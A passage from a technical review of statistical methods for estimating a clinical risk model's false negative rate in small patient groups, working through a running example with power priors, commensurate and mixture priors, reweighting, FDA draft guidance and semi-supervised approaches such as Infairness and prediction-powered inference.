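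- *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) proves that, in experiments that treat each person more than once, the test-then-pool interval covers too rarely even with no bias at all, and that this happens exactly when pooling is more efficient.
- *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026) simulated a trial with external records that misclassified some outcomes. Coverage was 60.8% with full pooling, 91.8% with a method that discounts conflicting data and 95.3% with no borrowing.
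- *B-CALM* (2026) uses an adaptive Bayesian method whose coverage was mostly close to 95% but dropped to 85.7% at a moderate bias, where the method was still borrowing.

Recent work mostly responds by asking the analyst to state how much bias is plausible. Kaplan and Liu (2025), in *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators*, centre the interval on the biased estimate and require only that this estimate's MSE be no larger than the unbiased estimate's. For the external FNR of 0.20, this means a bias of at most 0.14. The shorter version of their interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.38, a width of 0.36, compared with 0.57 for the internal interval calculated the same way. They leave open how to extend the method to weights chosen from the data, so it does not yet cover most of the estimates in the table above.

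Lin and colleagues compute an interval for each possible limit on the bias and report the limit at which the conclusion changes, which they call the b-value. Suppose the auditor in the running example weights by variance and estimates an FNR of 0.21, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.25 if the bias is zero. This would suggest that the small group has a lower FNR than the majority group, whose FNR is 0.30. The b-value is 0.39 internal standard errors, so a bias of 0.06 is enough to change the conclusion. Lin and colleagues prefer to calculate the b-value from soft thresholding, which requires numerical methods.

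*Beyond Exchangeability* (2026) uses the assumed limit to set both the weight and the interval, and recommends reporting results for a range of limits. A simple version for the running example replaces the bias with the limit in the best-weight formula, then widens the interval to allow for the largest bias the limit permits.

| Largest bias assumed | Weight | Estimated FNR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
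| 0 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.19 to 0.70 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 to 0.78 |

Each interval is valid only if the bias is within its limit. To halve the width of the internal interval, the auditor has to assume that the external FNR is within about 0.1 of the true internal one. The 12 internal cases cannot confirm this, so the auditor has to justify it using knowledge of how the two populations and their records differ.

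## External records with known outcomes: discounting and reweighting

In the running example, the external records include outcomes and the model's predictions. The model missed 60 of the group's 300 cases (members who had the outcome) in the external data and 6 of 12 in the internal data. The previous section treated the external figure's bias as a single unknown number. With individual records, the auditor can look for the source of the bias, correct the part that recorded characteristics explain, and discount the external data to allow for the rest.

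### When a false negative rate carries over

A group's FNR depends only on its cases. Let X stand for the characteristics that the model uses. If

P(X | Y = 1, A = a)

is the same in both datasets, the group's cases receive the same spread of scores in both, and the same share of them falls below the cut-off. The outcome can be far more common in one dataset than in the other. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove this for any model and cut-off. They give the example of a disease that becomes more common in one group between the year a hospital trains its model and the year it checks the model again.

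Other fairness measures depend on how common the outcome is. Suppose the model has an FNR of 0.20 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in a group of 1,000. If 100 members have the disease, the model marks 170 people as high risk, and 47% of them are ill. If 200 members have it, the model marks 240 people, and 67% of them are ill. An auditor could borrow the FNR from one setting for the other, but not the share marked high risk or the share of high-risk patients who are ill.

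Asiaee and Aryan consider their condition most plausible when the baseline risk or exposure changes but the link between characteristics and outcomes does not. An infection that spreads further in one group but causes the same symptoms would fit. The condition often fails when the outcome is more common because the patients are different. For example, a model might flag patients who have had an earlier hospital stay. Suppose 40% of those patients and 10% of all others have the outcome. If half of the group has had an earlier stay, the model's FNR is 0.20. At another hospital with the same two risks, where only a fifth of the group has had an earlier stay, the FNR is 0.50.

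Treatment can also violate the condition. If only one of two hospitals gives flagged patients an effective treatment, their ordinary FNRs will differ even if the model works equally well at both, so the auditor should compare counterfactual rates. The rest of this section assumes that treatment does not affect the outcome and that both datasets use the same cut-off and outcome definition.

### Reweighting by severity

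Suppose the model misses 10% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones at both the external and internal hospitals. In the external dataset, 80% of the group's cases are severe, so the FNR is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. In the internal population, 40% are severe, so the FNR is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. An auditor who borrowed the external figure would report about half the true rate because the group's cases are more often severe in the external dataset.

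To correct this, the auditor weights each external case by the internal share of its severity level divided by the external share. With 300 external cases:

| Severity | External cases | Missed | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 240 | 24 | 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 | 120 | 12 |
| Mild | 60 | 30 | 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 | 180 | 90 |
| All | 300 | 54 | | 300 | 102 |

The weighted FNR is 102 ÷ 300, or 0.34.

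The weights must make the external cases match the group's internal cases in severity, because the denominator of the FNR contains only cases. Matching the severity of all patients would work only if patients with the same characteristics had the same risk of the outcome at both hospitals. If that is true, the auditor can estimate the internal severity mix from every group member in the sample, perhaps 100 people instead of the 12 cases.

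Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the external FNR rises from 0.022 to 0.039, because the result relies heavily on 60 mild cases. The 0.039 is correct only if the auditor knows that 40% of internal cases are severe. If the 40% is estimated from the 12 internal cases, it has a standard error of 0.14, and the standard error of the reweighted FNR rises to 0.07. This is still half the standard error of the internal estimate, but the 300 external cases give only as much precision as about 47 internal ones. Even unlimited external cases would give no more precision than about 70 internal ones. The hospital's older admission records might show how severe the group's cases usually are, even if they contain no predictions.

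To match on several characteristics, an auditor can model the probability that a case comes from the internal data and weight each external case by the corresponding odds, a form of propensity score weighting. Matching on more characteristics makes the comparison fairer but reduces how much the auditor can borrow. In the extreme, an auditor who weighted the external cases to match the predictions of the 12 internal cases would get exactly 0.50 and learn nothing new.

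### What reweighting cannot fix

Reweighting cannot make up for a type of patient missing from the external data. If the external hospital records only severe cases, its data provide no evidence about the 50% miss rate in mild ones. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) lists sufficient overlap in the relevant characteristics as one of the basic conditions for extrapolating results between populations. It reviews 218 methods for doing so in clinical trials, where most of the methods in this section originated.

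Reweighting also cannot correct for differences that the records do not capture. For example, the external hospital might run fewer laboratory tests, so the model has less information about each patient and misses more cases at every level of severity. For trials, Wang and colleagues suggest that borrowing a comparison between treatment and control may be more robust than borrowing the outcome in one arm, since some differences between studies affect both arms. An auditor could similarly borrow the gap in FNR between groups. If the external FNR is 0.20 for the small group and 0.12 for the majority, the gap is 0.08. Adding it to the majority's internal FNR of 0.30 gives an estimate of 0.38 for the small group, rather than the 0.20 that the auditor would have borrowed directly. This assumes that the differences between the hospitals raise every group's FNR by the same amount, which may be easier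 to defend than assuming that the hospitals do not differ.

A harder problem arises when the model's prediction affects which outcomes are recorded. Suppose 100 group members at the external hospital have a disease, and the model misses 40 of them. If doctors test every flagged patient but only half of the others, the records show 20 misses among 80 known cases, an FNR of 0.25 instead of 0.40. Weighting by severity would not account for the 20 undiagnosed patients. Pfohl and colleagues warn that such selection can invalidate subgroup comparisons unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how it happened. Here the auditor would need to know how often doctors tested each kind of patient.

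### The power prior

Some bias usually remains after reweighting, so the auditor has to decide how much to trust the external cases. The power prior, a Bayesian method, counts each one as a fixed fraction of an internal case. The auditor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible FNR is before the internal data are considered. The auditor then updates it with those data to get a posterior distribution, which gives an estimate and an interval.

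Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, build the prior from the external data:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | external data)^a0 × π₀(θ)

Here θ is the FNR, L is the likelihood (the probability of the external data at each value of θ), and π₀ is the starting prior that the auditor would use without external data. The borrowing weight is a0, and a value of 1 treats external cases like internal ones. With a uniform starting prior, which treats every FNR as equally plausible, the estimate in the running example is

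(1 + 6 + 60 × a0) ÷ (2 + 12 + 300 × a0)

The extra 1 and 2 come from the uniform prior, which has the same effect as adding one missed case and one detected case.

| a0 | External cases counted | Estimated FNR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 0.36 | 0.19 to 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.26 |

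An a0 of 0.1 is less cautious than it sounds, because it adds 30 external cases to 12 internal ones. In a weighted average of the two rates, this gives the external rate a weight of 0.71. The plug-in rule from the previous section gave it a weight of 0.19, which corresponds to an a0 of about 0.009. If the external FNR has a bias of 0.3, an a0 of 0.1 results in more than twice the MSE of the internal estimate alone, and borrowing lowers the MSE only if a0 is below about 0.023.

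Wang and colleagues point out that the influence of the external data depends on a0 multiplied by the external sample size, so a large dataset can dominate even when it conflicts with the internal data. With 30,000 external cases, an a0 of 0.1 would add the equivalent of 3,000 cases to the audit. It is safer to decide how many cases the external data should count as, then divide by the number available to get a0.

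The intervals in the table also understate the uncertainty if the populations differ. The power prior assumes that both datasets have the same FNR, so a lower a0 widens the interval without allowing for bias in either direction. At a0 = 0.1, the interval excludes the internal rate of 0.50.

### Learning a0 from the data

Ibrahim and Chen also proposed giving a0 its own prior and updating it along with the FNR. They tested this on the HIV drug zidovudine, using 823 patients from an earlier trial as external data for a later trial with 183. With a prior centred on an a0 of 0.5, the average a0 after updating was between 0.02 and 0.13, depending on how tightly the prior clustered around 0.5. With a prior centred on 0.99, the average was 0.53, and the 95% interval for the treatment effect excluded zero only in this case. The conclusion about the drug therefore depended on the prior for a0, and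 few people would have firm views about what that prior should be. Ibrahim and Chen recommend repeating the analysis with several priors.

The original formula also had a flaw, which later statisticians corrected by adding a constant that depends on the weight a0. In the running example, the probability of 60 misses among 300 cases in one particular order is about 10⁻⁶⁵, while the probability of 60 misses in any order is about 1 in 17. Both describe the same evidence about the FNR. But when the auditor raises the first number to the power a0, increasing a0 greatly shrinks the result, so the learned weight is close to zero even if the datasets agree. This may partly explain the low weights in the zidovudine example.

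The corrected version, called the modified power prior, has a different problem, which is that a small internal dataset hardly changes the weight a0, whether or not it agrees with the external data. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. In the running example, where the model missed 6 of the 12 internal cases, uniform priors on both a0 and the FNR give an average a0 of about 0.40. If the model had missed 2 cases, which is close to the external rate, the average would have been 0.52.

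Bennett and colleagues reduce the distribution of a0 to a single number and try both its average and its most likely value. In the running example, the most likely value is about 0.006. The estimated FNR is 0.23 with the average and 0.47 with the most likely value, so this technical choice alone moves the small group's estimated rate from below the majority's to well above it.

Neelon (2010) found that the modified power prior may reduce the influence of external data more than desired in large datasets with several parameters, and advised practitioners to consider a fixed a0 based on expert opinion.

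### Commensurate priors

A commensurate prior allows the two populations to have different FNRs. Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin (2012), in *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials*, developed versions of it for common regression models. For an error rate, the prior centres the log-odds of the internal FNR on the log-odds of the external one:

internal log-odds ~ Normal(external log-odds, 1/τ)

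The parameter τ (tau) sets how close the auditor expects the two rates to be. A very large τ amounts to pooling, and a τ near zero amounts to ignoring the external data. In the running example, if the auditor expects a typical difference of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise an FNR from 0.20 to 0.29, the estimate is about 0.32. If the auditor expects a typical difference of 1, enough to raise it from 0.20 to 0.40, the estimate is about 0.42.

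For a fixed τ and approximately normal estimates, the commensurate prior is equivalent to a power prior. Under Wang and colleagues' formula for the simplest case, a typical difference of 0.5 corresponds to an a0 of 0.077, so the 300 external cases count as 23. With 30,000 external cases, the same τ would imply an a0 of about 0.0008, and they would count as 25. The commensurate prior therefore limits the influence of a large dataset automatically, unlike a fixed a0. It is also easier to discuss with people who know the hospitals, because they may have a view on how much error rates usually vary between hospitals.

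To make the borrowing adaptive, the auditor can either choose the value of τ that best fits the two datasets or give τ a prior and update it. The first approach gives an FNR of 0.44 in the running example, about the same as the plug-in rule. The second makes the answer depend on another prior that is hard to choose. Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear in advance how much that prior will affect borrowing at different levels of agreement between the datasets.

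One pair of datasets provides only one observed difference for estimating τ. With records from several outside hospitals, the auditor could set the discount by how much the group's FNR varies among them. Trial statisticians call the result a meta-analytic predictive prior. It treats the audited hospital as another draw from the same collection, which is reasonable only if the auditor knows of no relevant difference between it and the others.

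### Robust mixture priors

The robust mixture prior leaves open the possibility that the external data are irrelevant. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, added a vague component to a prior built from earlier trials so that it would react faster to a conflict with new data. With one external dataset, the prior is

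(1 − m) × external prior + m × uniform prior

where m is the probability, chosen in advance, that the populations differ in some systematic way. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes the two parts as competing models and m as the amount of scepticism about borrowing.

The internal data then update m, the weight on the uniform prior, according to how probable those data were under each prior. Under the uniform prior, every count from 0 to 12 misses is equally likely, so the probability of the observed 6 is 1/13, or 0.077. Under the external prior, it is 0.018. The observed count is 4.4 times as likely under the uniform prior, so an m of 0.5 rises to 0.81.

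| m chosen in advance | m after 6 misses in 12 | Estimated FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

If the model had missed 9 of the 12, even an m of 0.1 would have risen to 0.99, and the estimate would have been 0.71. The prior therefore protects well against a large conflict, but the estimate still depends heavily on the auditor's judgement when the gap is moderate. Moderate gaps are also where adaptive borrowing is most likely to do harm, as described in the previous section.

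The estimate of 0.31 is an average of two different answers, and few of the plausible values are close to it. After updating, there is about a two-thirds chance that the external data apply and the FNR is near 0.21, and a one-third chance that they don't and the FNR is probably between 0.25 and 0.75. An auditor should therefore report both estimates along with the combined 95% interval, which runs from about 0.17 to 0.69.

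### Effective sample size

The parameters a0, τ and m are not directly comparable, so statisticians often convert them into an effective sample size, the number of internal cases that would provide as much information as the prior. For a power prior with a uniform initial prior, the effective sample size is 300 × a0 + 2. An a0 of 0.1 therefore gives a prior worth 32 cases, compared with 12 in the audit sample, so the external data outweigh the audit data.

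The effective sample size of a mixture prior depends on the method used to calculate it. When m is 0.1, averaging the sizes of the prior's two parts gives 272 cases, but a simple prior with the same mean and variance as the mixture is equivalent to only about 10 cases. The first figure mostly reflects how precise the external data are if they apply, while the second also reflects doubt about whether they apply. Bennett and colleagues note that published methods can disagree in this way, so a report should name the method used.

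The figure can also fall after the auditor sees the internal data. The second method puts the posterior for an m of 0.1 at about 8 cases, fewer than the 14 the auditor would have had with the uniform prior alone. The conflict between the datasets leaves the auditor less certain than if they had never looked at the external data. Borrowing was meant to reduce uncertainty, but the increase accurately reflects the auditor's position.

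### Regulatory guidance on borrowing

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on these methods, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The guidance is non-binding and still a draft. It covers trials of medicines, not audits of prediction models, but much of its advice applies to the same statistical problem.

The FDA distinguishes static discounting, which borrows with a fixed weight, from dynamic discounting, which borrows with an adaptive weight. A power prior with a fixed a0 is static, while mixture and commensurate priors are dynamic. The FDA's draft says that dynamic methods often have lower bias and MSE when the datasets conflict, but require more choices, such as how quickly borrowing should decline as the gap grows. It does not prescribe a method or a standard amount of borrowing.

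Companies must instead justify the amount by showing how relevant the external data are. The draft lists the age of the data and differences in population, outcome measurement and standards of care. It recommends individual patient records over published summaries because they let analysts adjust for patients' characteristics. An auditor with only another hospital's published FNR could not make the severity correction described above.

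The FDA also wants companies to simulate conflicts between the prior and the new data before a trial starts, report the effective sample size over the whole range of plausible results, and repeat the final analysis with different amounts of borrowing. An audit could present the repeated analyses in a table like the one for a0 above.

The draft is more permissive about false positives than the usual standard for trials. Companies normally have to keep the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective at or below 2.5%. Under such a strict limit, borrowing typically adds no power, as the previous section explained. The FDA accepts that the usual limit may not suit a trial that borrows, and allows a company to agree with the agency on a criterion based on the posterior distribution. The conclusion then depends strongly on the prior, which is why the draft requires so much justification for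 it. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reported that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, warned that companies could find parts of the guidance too burdensome.

Fixing the prior in advance may be even more important in a fairness audit. In the running example, the majority group's FNR is 0.30, while the small group's estimated FNR is 0.50 if a0 is 0 and 0.21 if a0 is 1. An auditor who chooses a0 after seeing the results can therefore choose which group appears worse off. The FDA asks companies to describe every external source they considered, explain why they left any out, and show that they did not select data for their favourable results. A hospital auditing its own model could do the same before anyone opens the outcome file.

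## Unlabelled records from the same population: semi-supervised audits

Hospitals usually have far more predictions than confirmed outcomes. For example, a clinician may need 10 minutes to read a discharge summary to find out whether the patient had depression. Reviewing 1,000 summaries would take about 170 hours, while a risk model can score them all almost instantly. Semi-supervised methods combine a few records with known outcomes (labelled records) with many that have none. Ideally, both come from the population where the model is used. The unlabelled records must contain the model's predictions, since records without predictions can only help to fit a group-membership model.

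### Infairness

Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, call their method Infairness. The auditor fits a model of the outcome to a group's labelled records, then uses it to impute an outcome for every unlabelled member, in the form of a probability. With S for the binary prediction (1 means high risk) and m for the imputed probability, the group's true positive rate is

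TPR(a) = Σ S × m ÷ Σ m

and its FNR is

FNR(a) = 1 − TPR(a) = Σ (1 − S) × m ÷ Σ m

where the sums run over the group's unlabelled members.

Wastvedt and colleagues also added up predicted risks instead of counting cases, but they fitted one outcome model to all groups. Gao and Gronsbell fitted a separate model for each group, so they didn't have to assume that similar patients in different groups have the same risk, but they had to learn each group's risks from its own labels.

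Suppose the 12 cases in the running example, including the 6 the model missed, were among 100 labelled members, and the model marked 80 of these members as low risk and 20 as high risk. The outcome rate was 6 in 80 (7.5%) among low-risk members and 6 in 20 (30%) among high-risk ones. The simplest imputation model uses these two rates as its probabilities of the outcome.

Suppose the hospital has 5,000 unlabelled members of the group, and the model marked only 15% of them as high risk. The auditor would expect 319 missed cases among the 4,250 low-risk members and 225 detected cases among the other 750. The estimated FNR is 319 ÷ 544, or 0.59, instead of 0.50. By chance, the labelled sample contained too many high-risk members, and the auditor used the unlabelled records to correct for this.

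### Why the imputation model can be wrong

Gao and Gronsbell use logistic regression with a flexible curve for the risk score, and they can add other characteristics such as age. They always include an intercept, the score and the binary prediction. Logistic regression chooses its coefficients so that, for every variable B in the model,

Σ B × (Y − m) = 0

over the labelled records, where Y is the observed outcome. For the intercept, B is 1 for everyone, so the imputed cases add up to the observed cases. For the binary prediction, B is 1 only for high-risk members, so the totals also agree among them, and therefore among low-risk members too.

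The FNR depends only on the number of cases among low-risk members and the number overall. A fitted curve with the wrong shape can still get both numbers right. If the labelled records are a random sample of the pool, this agreement carries over to the unlabelled records, apart from sampling error. Gao and Gronsbell add a small penalty to stabilise the fit. The penalty makes the equation slightly inexact, but this effect disappears as the sample grows. For other measures, such as the Brier score, they include the score itself.

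A poor curve can still reduce precision. Gao and Gronsbell prove that, in large samples, their estimator has lower variance than an estimate from the labels alone if the imputation model is correct, but they have no such guarantee if the model is wrong.

### How much precision the unlabelled records add

Their variance formulas imply that, if the imputation model is correct and the pool is very large, the variance of a group's FNR falls by a fraction equal to the average imputed risk among the group's cases. This average weights each case by (S − TPR)², which is the same for every case when the FNR is 0.50.

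In the running example, half of the cases have an imputed risk of 7.5% and half have a risk of 30%, so the variance falls by 19%. The standard error drops from 0.144 to 0.130, as if the auditor had found 15 cases instead of 12. If the typical case had an imputed risk of 60%, the 12 cases would give as precise an estimate as 30 cases without the unlabelled records. Unlabelled records therefore help most when the outcome is almost clear from the recorded data, as a past diagnosis often is from a discharge summary. They help much less with an uncommon future event such as readmission, however many the hospital has.

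Gao and Gronsbell simulated a fairly common outcome, with a prevalence of about 30%. Each simulation had 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled records, and they repeated each setting 10,000 times. In the more realistic set, they trained a logistic risk model on ten characteristics and kept five others for the imputation. They generated outcomes in four ways, most of which the risk model could not represent well. Infairness had little bias in all four, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference between groups about 95% of the time.

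Adding the five extra characteristics improved efficiency by 16% to 37% in two settings and by about 10% in the others. But it also makes the imputation model larger. The simplest version then has 7 coefficients per group and the richest has 37, which is far too many for a group with 12 cases.

One run comes close to the small-group problem. It had 100 labelled records, with about 40 in the smaller group, including roughly 12 cases. Infairness intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, but no less often than intervals based on the labelled records alone. Gao and Gronsbell attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the variance in a small group.

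### Audits of depression and chest X-ray models

Gao and Gronsbell then audited a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, with data from patients admitted to intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They had labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. They could use age, sex, marital status and insurance to impute the missing labels.

Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps in TPR and FPR by at least 43.5% compared with using the labels alone. Matching that precision with labels alone would have taken about 1,540 labels instead of 872. The intervals were about a quarter narrower, but the differences between White and non-White patients were not significant under any of the methods. The comparison provides little evidence about small groups, because Gao and Gronsbell merged all non-White patients, about 27% of the total,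 into one category.

Their supplement describes a second audit, of a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The audit compared women with men, using 500 images labelled by radiologists and 64,740 unlabelled ones. The variance of the estimated gap in TPR fell by 60.9%. For the gap in FPR, the supplement gives a reduction of 56.3%, but the relative efficiency it reports, 1.97, implies a reduction of 49%. The Infairness interval suggested that the TPR might differ between the sexes. Neither audit can show whether the estimates were accurate, since nobody knows the true outcomes in the unlabelled records.

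### Beta calibration and its failure

An earlier method shows what can happen when the imputation model lacks this protection. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, convert each score s into a probability with a formula called beta calibration:

log-odds of the outcome = c + a × log(s) − b × log(1 − s)

The method estimates a, b and c separately for each group, with a shared prior that pulls the groups' values together. It needs few labels because it learns only three numbers per group, and it often greatly reduced error. The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated TPR gap between women and men for two models that predict income from US census data.

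| Labelled records | Neural network, labels only | Neural network, beta calibration | Naive Bayes, labels only | Naive Bayes, beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21.8 | 5.5 | 21.1 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 17.8 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.4 |
| 200 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 13.4 | 11.5 |

For the naive Bayes classifier, beta calibration's error barely changed between 40 and 200 labels, as we would expect if most of the error was bias from a calibration curve of the wrong shape. Ji and colleagues warned that such bias could persist, and found that their intervals tended to become overconfident as labels increased. The problem was still mild in their own tests, where coverage of the 95% intervals with 100 labels ranged from 92.3% to 99.3% across nine comparisons.

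Gao and Gronsbell simulated a much worse case, in which the score's relation to the outcome depended, in one group, on a second characteristic that beta calibration doesn't use. With 400 labels, the method substantially underestimated the gap in TPR, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, coverage fell below 40%. They used a version without the shared prior, but the prior's influence would have shrunk as the number of labels grew.

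A constant bias can explain both figures. Coverage of 70% corresponds to a bias of about 1.4 standard errors. With 1,000 labels the standard error is smaller, so the same bias is 2.3 standard errors and coverage drops to about 38%. With only 100 labels, coverage would have been close to 90%, and the auditor would have had little sign of the bias.

The failure occurs because beta calibration's regression leaves out the binary prediction. Its intercept makes the total number of cases right, but the number on each side of the cut-off can still be wrong. If a group has 60 cases on each side, the curve might assign 40 to the low-risk side and 80 to the high-risk side, which gives an FNR of 0.33 instead of 0.50. By the argument above, adding the binary prediction to the regression would remove this bias in large samples.

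Even so, beta calibration had a lower MSE than labels alone in the simulation where its coverage was 70%. An auditor who needs a single best guess for a very small group could reasonably use it. But an auditor who relied on its interval would be too confident and would think the model fairer than it is.

### SSME: using several models' scores

Both methods learn the relation between scores and outcomes from labelled records alone. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation (SSME), which also learns it from unlabelled records, using scores from several models that predict the same outcome. SSME treats the scores as a mixture of two distributions, one for people with the outcome and one for people without it. It starts with a guess at each unlabelled person's outcome, estimates the two distributions,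 uses them to revise the guesses, and repeats. If several good models give a person high scores, that person probably has the outcome, even if few labelled people look similar.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on subgroups of emergency patients, using models that predict death or transfer to intensive care. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled records, the error in SSME's estimates was 5.3 times smaller than with labels alone for groups defined by sex, 2.6 times smaller for race and 2.4 times smaller for age. Beta calibration did almost as well for race and age, reducing error by factors of about 2.4 and 2.2.

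These results are only indirectly relevant to the FNR, because they average over accuracy, calibration error and two measures of ranking, but not the FNR itself. Only 6% of patients had the outcome, so 20 labelled records would typically contain one or two cases across all groups. The labels-only method was also easy to beat, because it used the model's overall performance whenever a group had no labelled members.

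A more serious limitation is that SSME applies the same relation between scores and outcomes to every group. This is Wastvedt and colleagues' independence assumption, with scores in place of covariates. If the models scored patients only by whether they had been in hospital before, as in the earlier example, SSME, like their estimator, would report an FNR of about 0.23 for both groups and hide a real disparity. SSME can produce an estimate for a group with no labels only because it makes this assumption.

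### Prediction-powered inference

Infairness is closely related to a general recipe from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which uses labelled records to correct an estimate built on predictions. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give its simplest form, for an average:

estimate = mean prediction in the pool + mean of (outcome − prediction) in the labelled records

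Suppose a group's predicted risks average 10% in the pool and 11% in the labelled records, where 12% of members had the outcome. The predictions were one percentage point too low on average in the labelled records, so the auditor adds one point to the pool's average and estimates an outcome rate of 11%. This is lower than the 12% observed because the labelled members had higher predicted risks than the pool. The correction removes bias even when the predictions are poor.

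To estimate an FNR, the auditor can do this twice, once for the share of members who are missed cases and once for the share who are cases, then divide the first by the second. Infairness needs no separate correction because its regression already makes the differences on the labelled records add up to zero. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applies the method to a model's accuracy and other measures.

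Poor predictions can make the corrected estimate noisier than one based on the labels alone. To prevent this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the predictions by a borrowing weight, λ, which is small when the predictions are weakly related to the outcome. The paper claims that the resulting intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this guarantee holds only in large samples, because the auditor has to estimate λ from the same few labels.

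Mani and colleagues found that, for normally distributed data and a very large pool, the correlation between predictions and outcomes must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the method to help, where n is the number of labelled records. The threshold is 0.10 with 100 records and 0.32 with 12. In the running example, the correlation between the binary prediction and the outcome is 0.28, so the method would probably help with 100 labelled group members but not with 12. These thresholds are only a rough guide because the outcome is yes or no, not normally distributed.

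### Which records have labels

All of these methods need the labelled records to represent the pool. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose records for review at random. Gao and Gronsbell note that the auditor can also set the number of records to review from each group and choose them at random within the group. This is very useful for a small group. If it makes up 1.5% of patients, 872 labels chosen from the whole pool would include about 13 of its members, perhaps one or two of them cases. The auditor could instead review 200 members and, at a 12% outcome rate, would find about 24 cases. Doubling the labelled members from 100 to 200 halves the variance, while the imputation in the running example reduced it by only 19%.

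Clinical decisions often determine which outcomes a hospital knows. In the previous section's example, doctors tested everyone the model flagged but only half of the other patients, so counting only known cases gave an FNR of 0.25 instead of 0.40.

Imputation can correct this if the auditor treats untested patients as unlabelled, not as healthy, and calculates the FNR over all members of the group. Suppose the model flagged 200 members, 60 of whom had the disease, and did not flag the other 800. If doctors tested a random 400 of those 800 and found 20 cases, the disease rate among unflagged members is about 5%. That implies about 40 missed cases among all 800, so the FNR is 40/(60 + 40), or 0.40. If the chance of testing also depends on other recorded characteristics, the auditor can weight each labelled patient by the inverse of that chance.

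No such correction is available when the chance of a label depends on the outcome itself, for instance because only the sickest patients return to the same hospital. Song and colleagues showed this with 46,418 records of house prices, by making expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to have a label. Every method they tried was biased, including analysing the labelled records alone, and the bias generally grew with the multiplier.

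The auditor must also exclude patients whose records the hospital used to train the risk model, because the model's errors on those patients are unusually small. When Song and colleagues used the same house records to train a model and to correct its predictions, coverage of some 90% intervals fell to about 50%. Coverage stayed close to 90% when they trained the model on separate data.

### If the pool comes from another hospital

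An auditor might want to use another hospital's unlabelled records as the pool. In Infairness, these records supply only the distribution of scores, predictions and other characteristics within the group, so the group's members at the other hospital need to have the same mix of scores as those at the auditor's own. If the same score corresponds to a different risk there, the estimate isn't affected, because the outcome model comes entirely from internal labels.

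In the running example, the true internal FNR is 0.50 if the model marks 20% of the group's members as high risk and the outcome occurs in 30% of those members and 7.5% of the rest. The table applies these two outcome rates to a very large pool in which the model marks a different share as high risk.

| Share marked high risk in the pool | Estimated FNR | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | +0.19 |
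| 20% (same as internal) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| 30% | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| 50% | 0.20 | −0.30 |

The bias keeps growing with the divergence because Infairness always uses the pool in full, like a fixed borrowing weight of 1. The adaptive weight in *PPI++* would not solve the problem, because it depends on how closely predictions track outcomes in the labelled records and can stay high even when the pool is very different from those records.

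The auditor can check for this kind of divergence without outcomes from the other hospital. Song and colleagues recommend comparing the distributions of recorded characteristics in the labelled and unlabelled records. For an FNR, the auditor should make this comparison within the small group and include the scores among the characteristics. With 100 labelled members, the share marked high risk has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the comparison would usually detect a pool with a share of 30% but miss one with 25%. If the distributions differ, the auditor can reweight the pool to match the internal population, as with the external cases in the previous section.

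The auditor would need a good estimate of the internal mix to do this, and the best source is the hospital's own unlabelled records. If those are available, the auditor can use them as the pool and doesn't need the other hospital's records.

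## Auditing small groups without external data

Borrowing from another dataset always requires an assumption about how two populations compare, which an auditor can avoid by using only the audit sample. The 12 cases in the running example are patients the model scored at the hospital that uses it, so the hospital cannot attribute the result to patients from elsewhere. If the sample is random, these cases give an unbiased estimate of the group's error rate, and the auditor does not have to choose a borrowing weight or defend a limit on the bias. The loss of precision is also smaller than it looks, because adaptive borrowing cannot produce a much shorter interval that holds at every possible bias.

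### Size-adaptive testing

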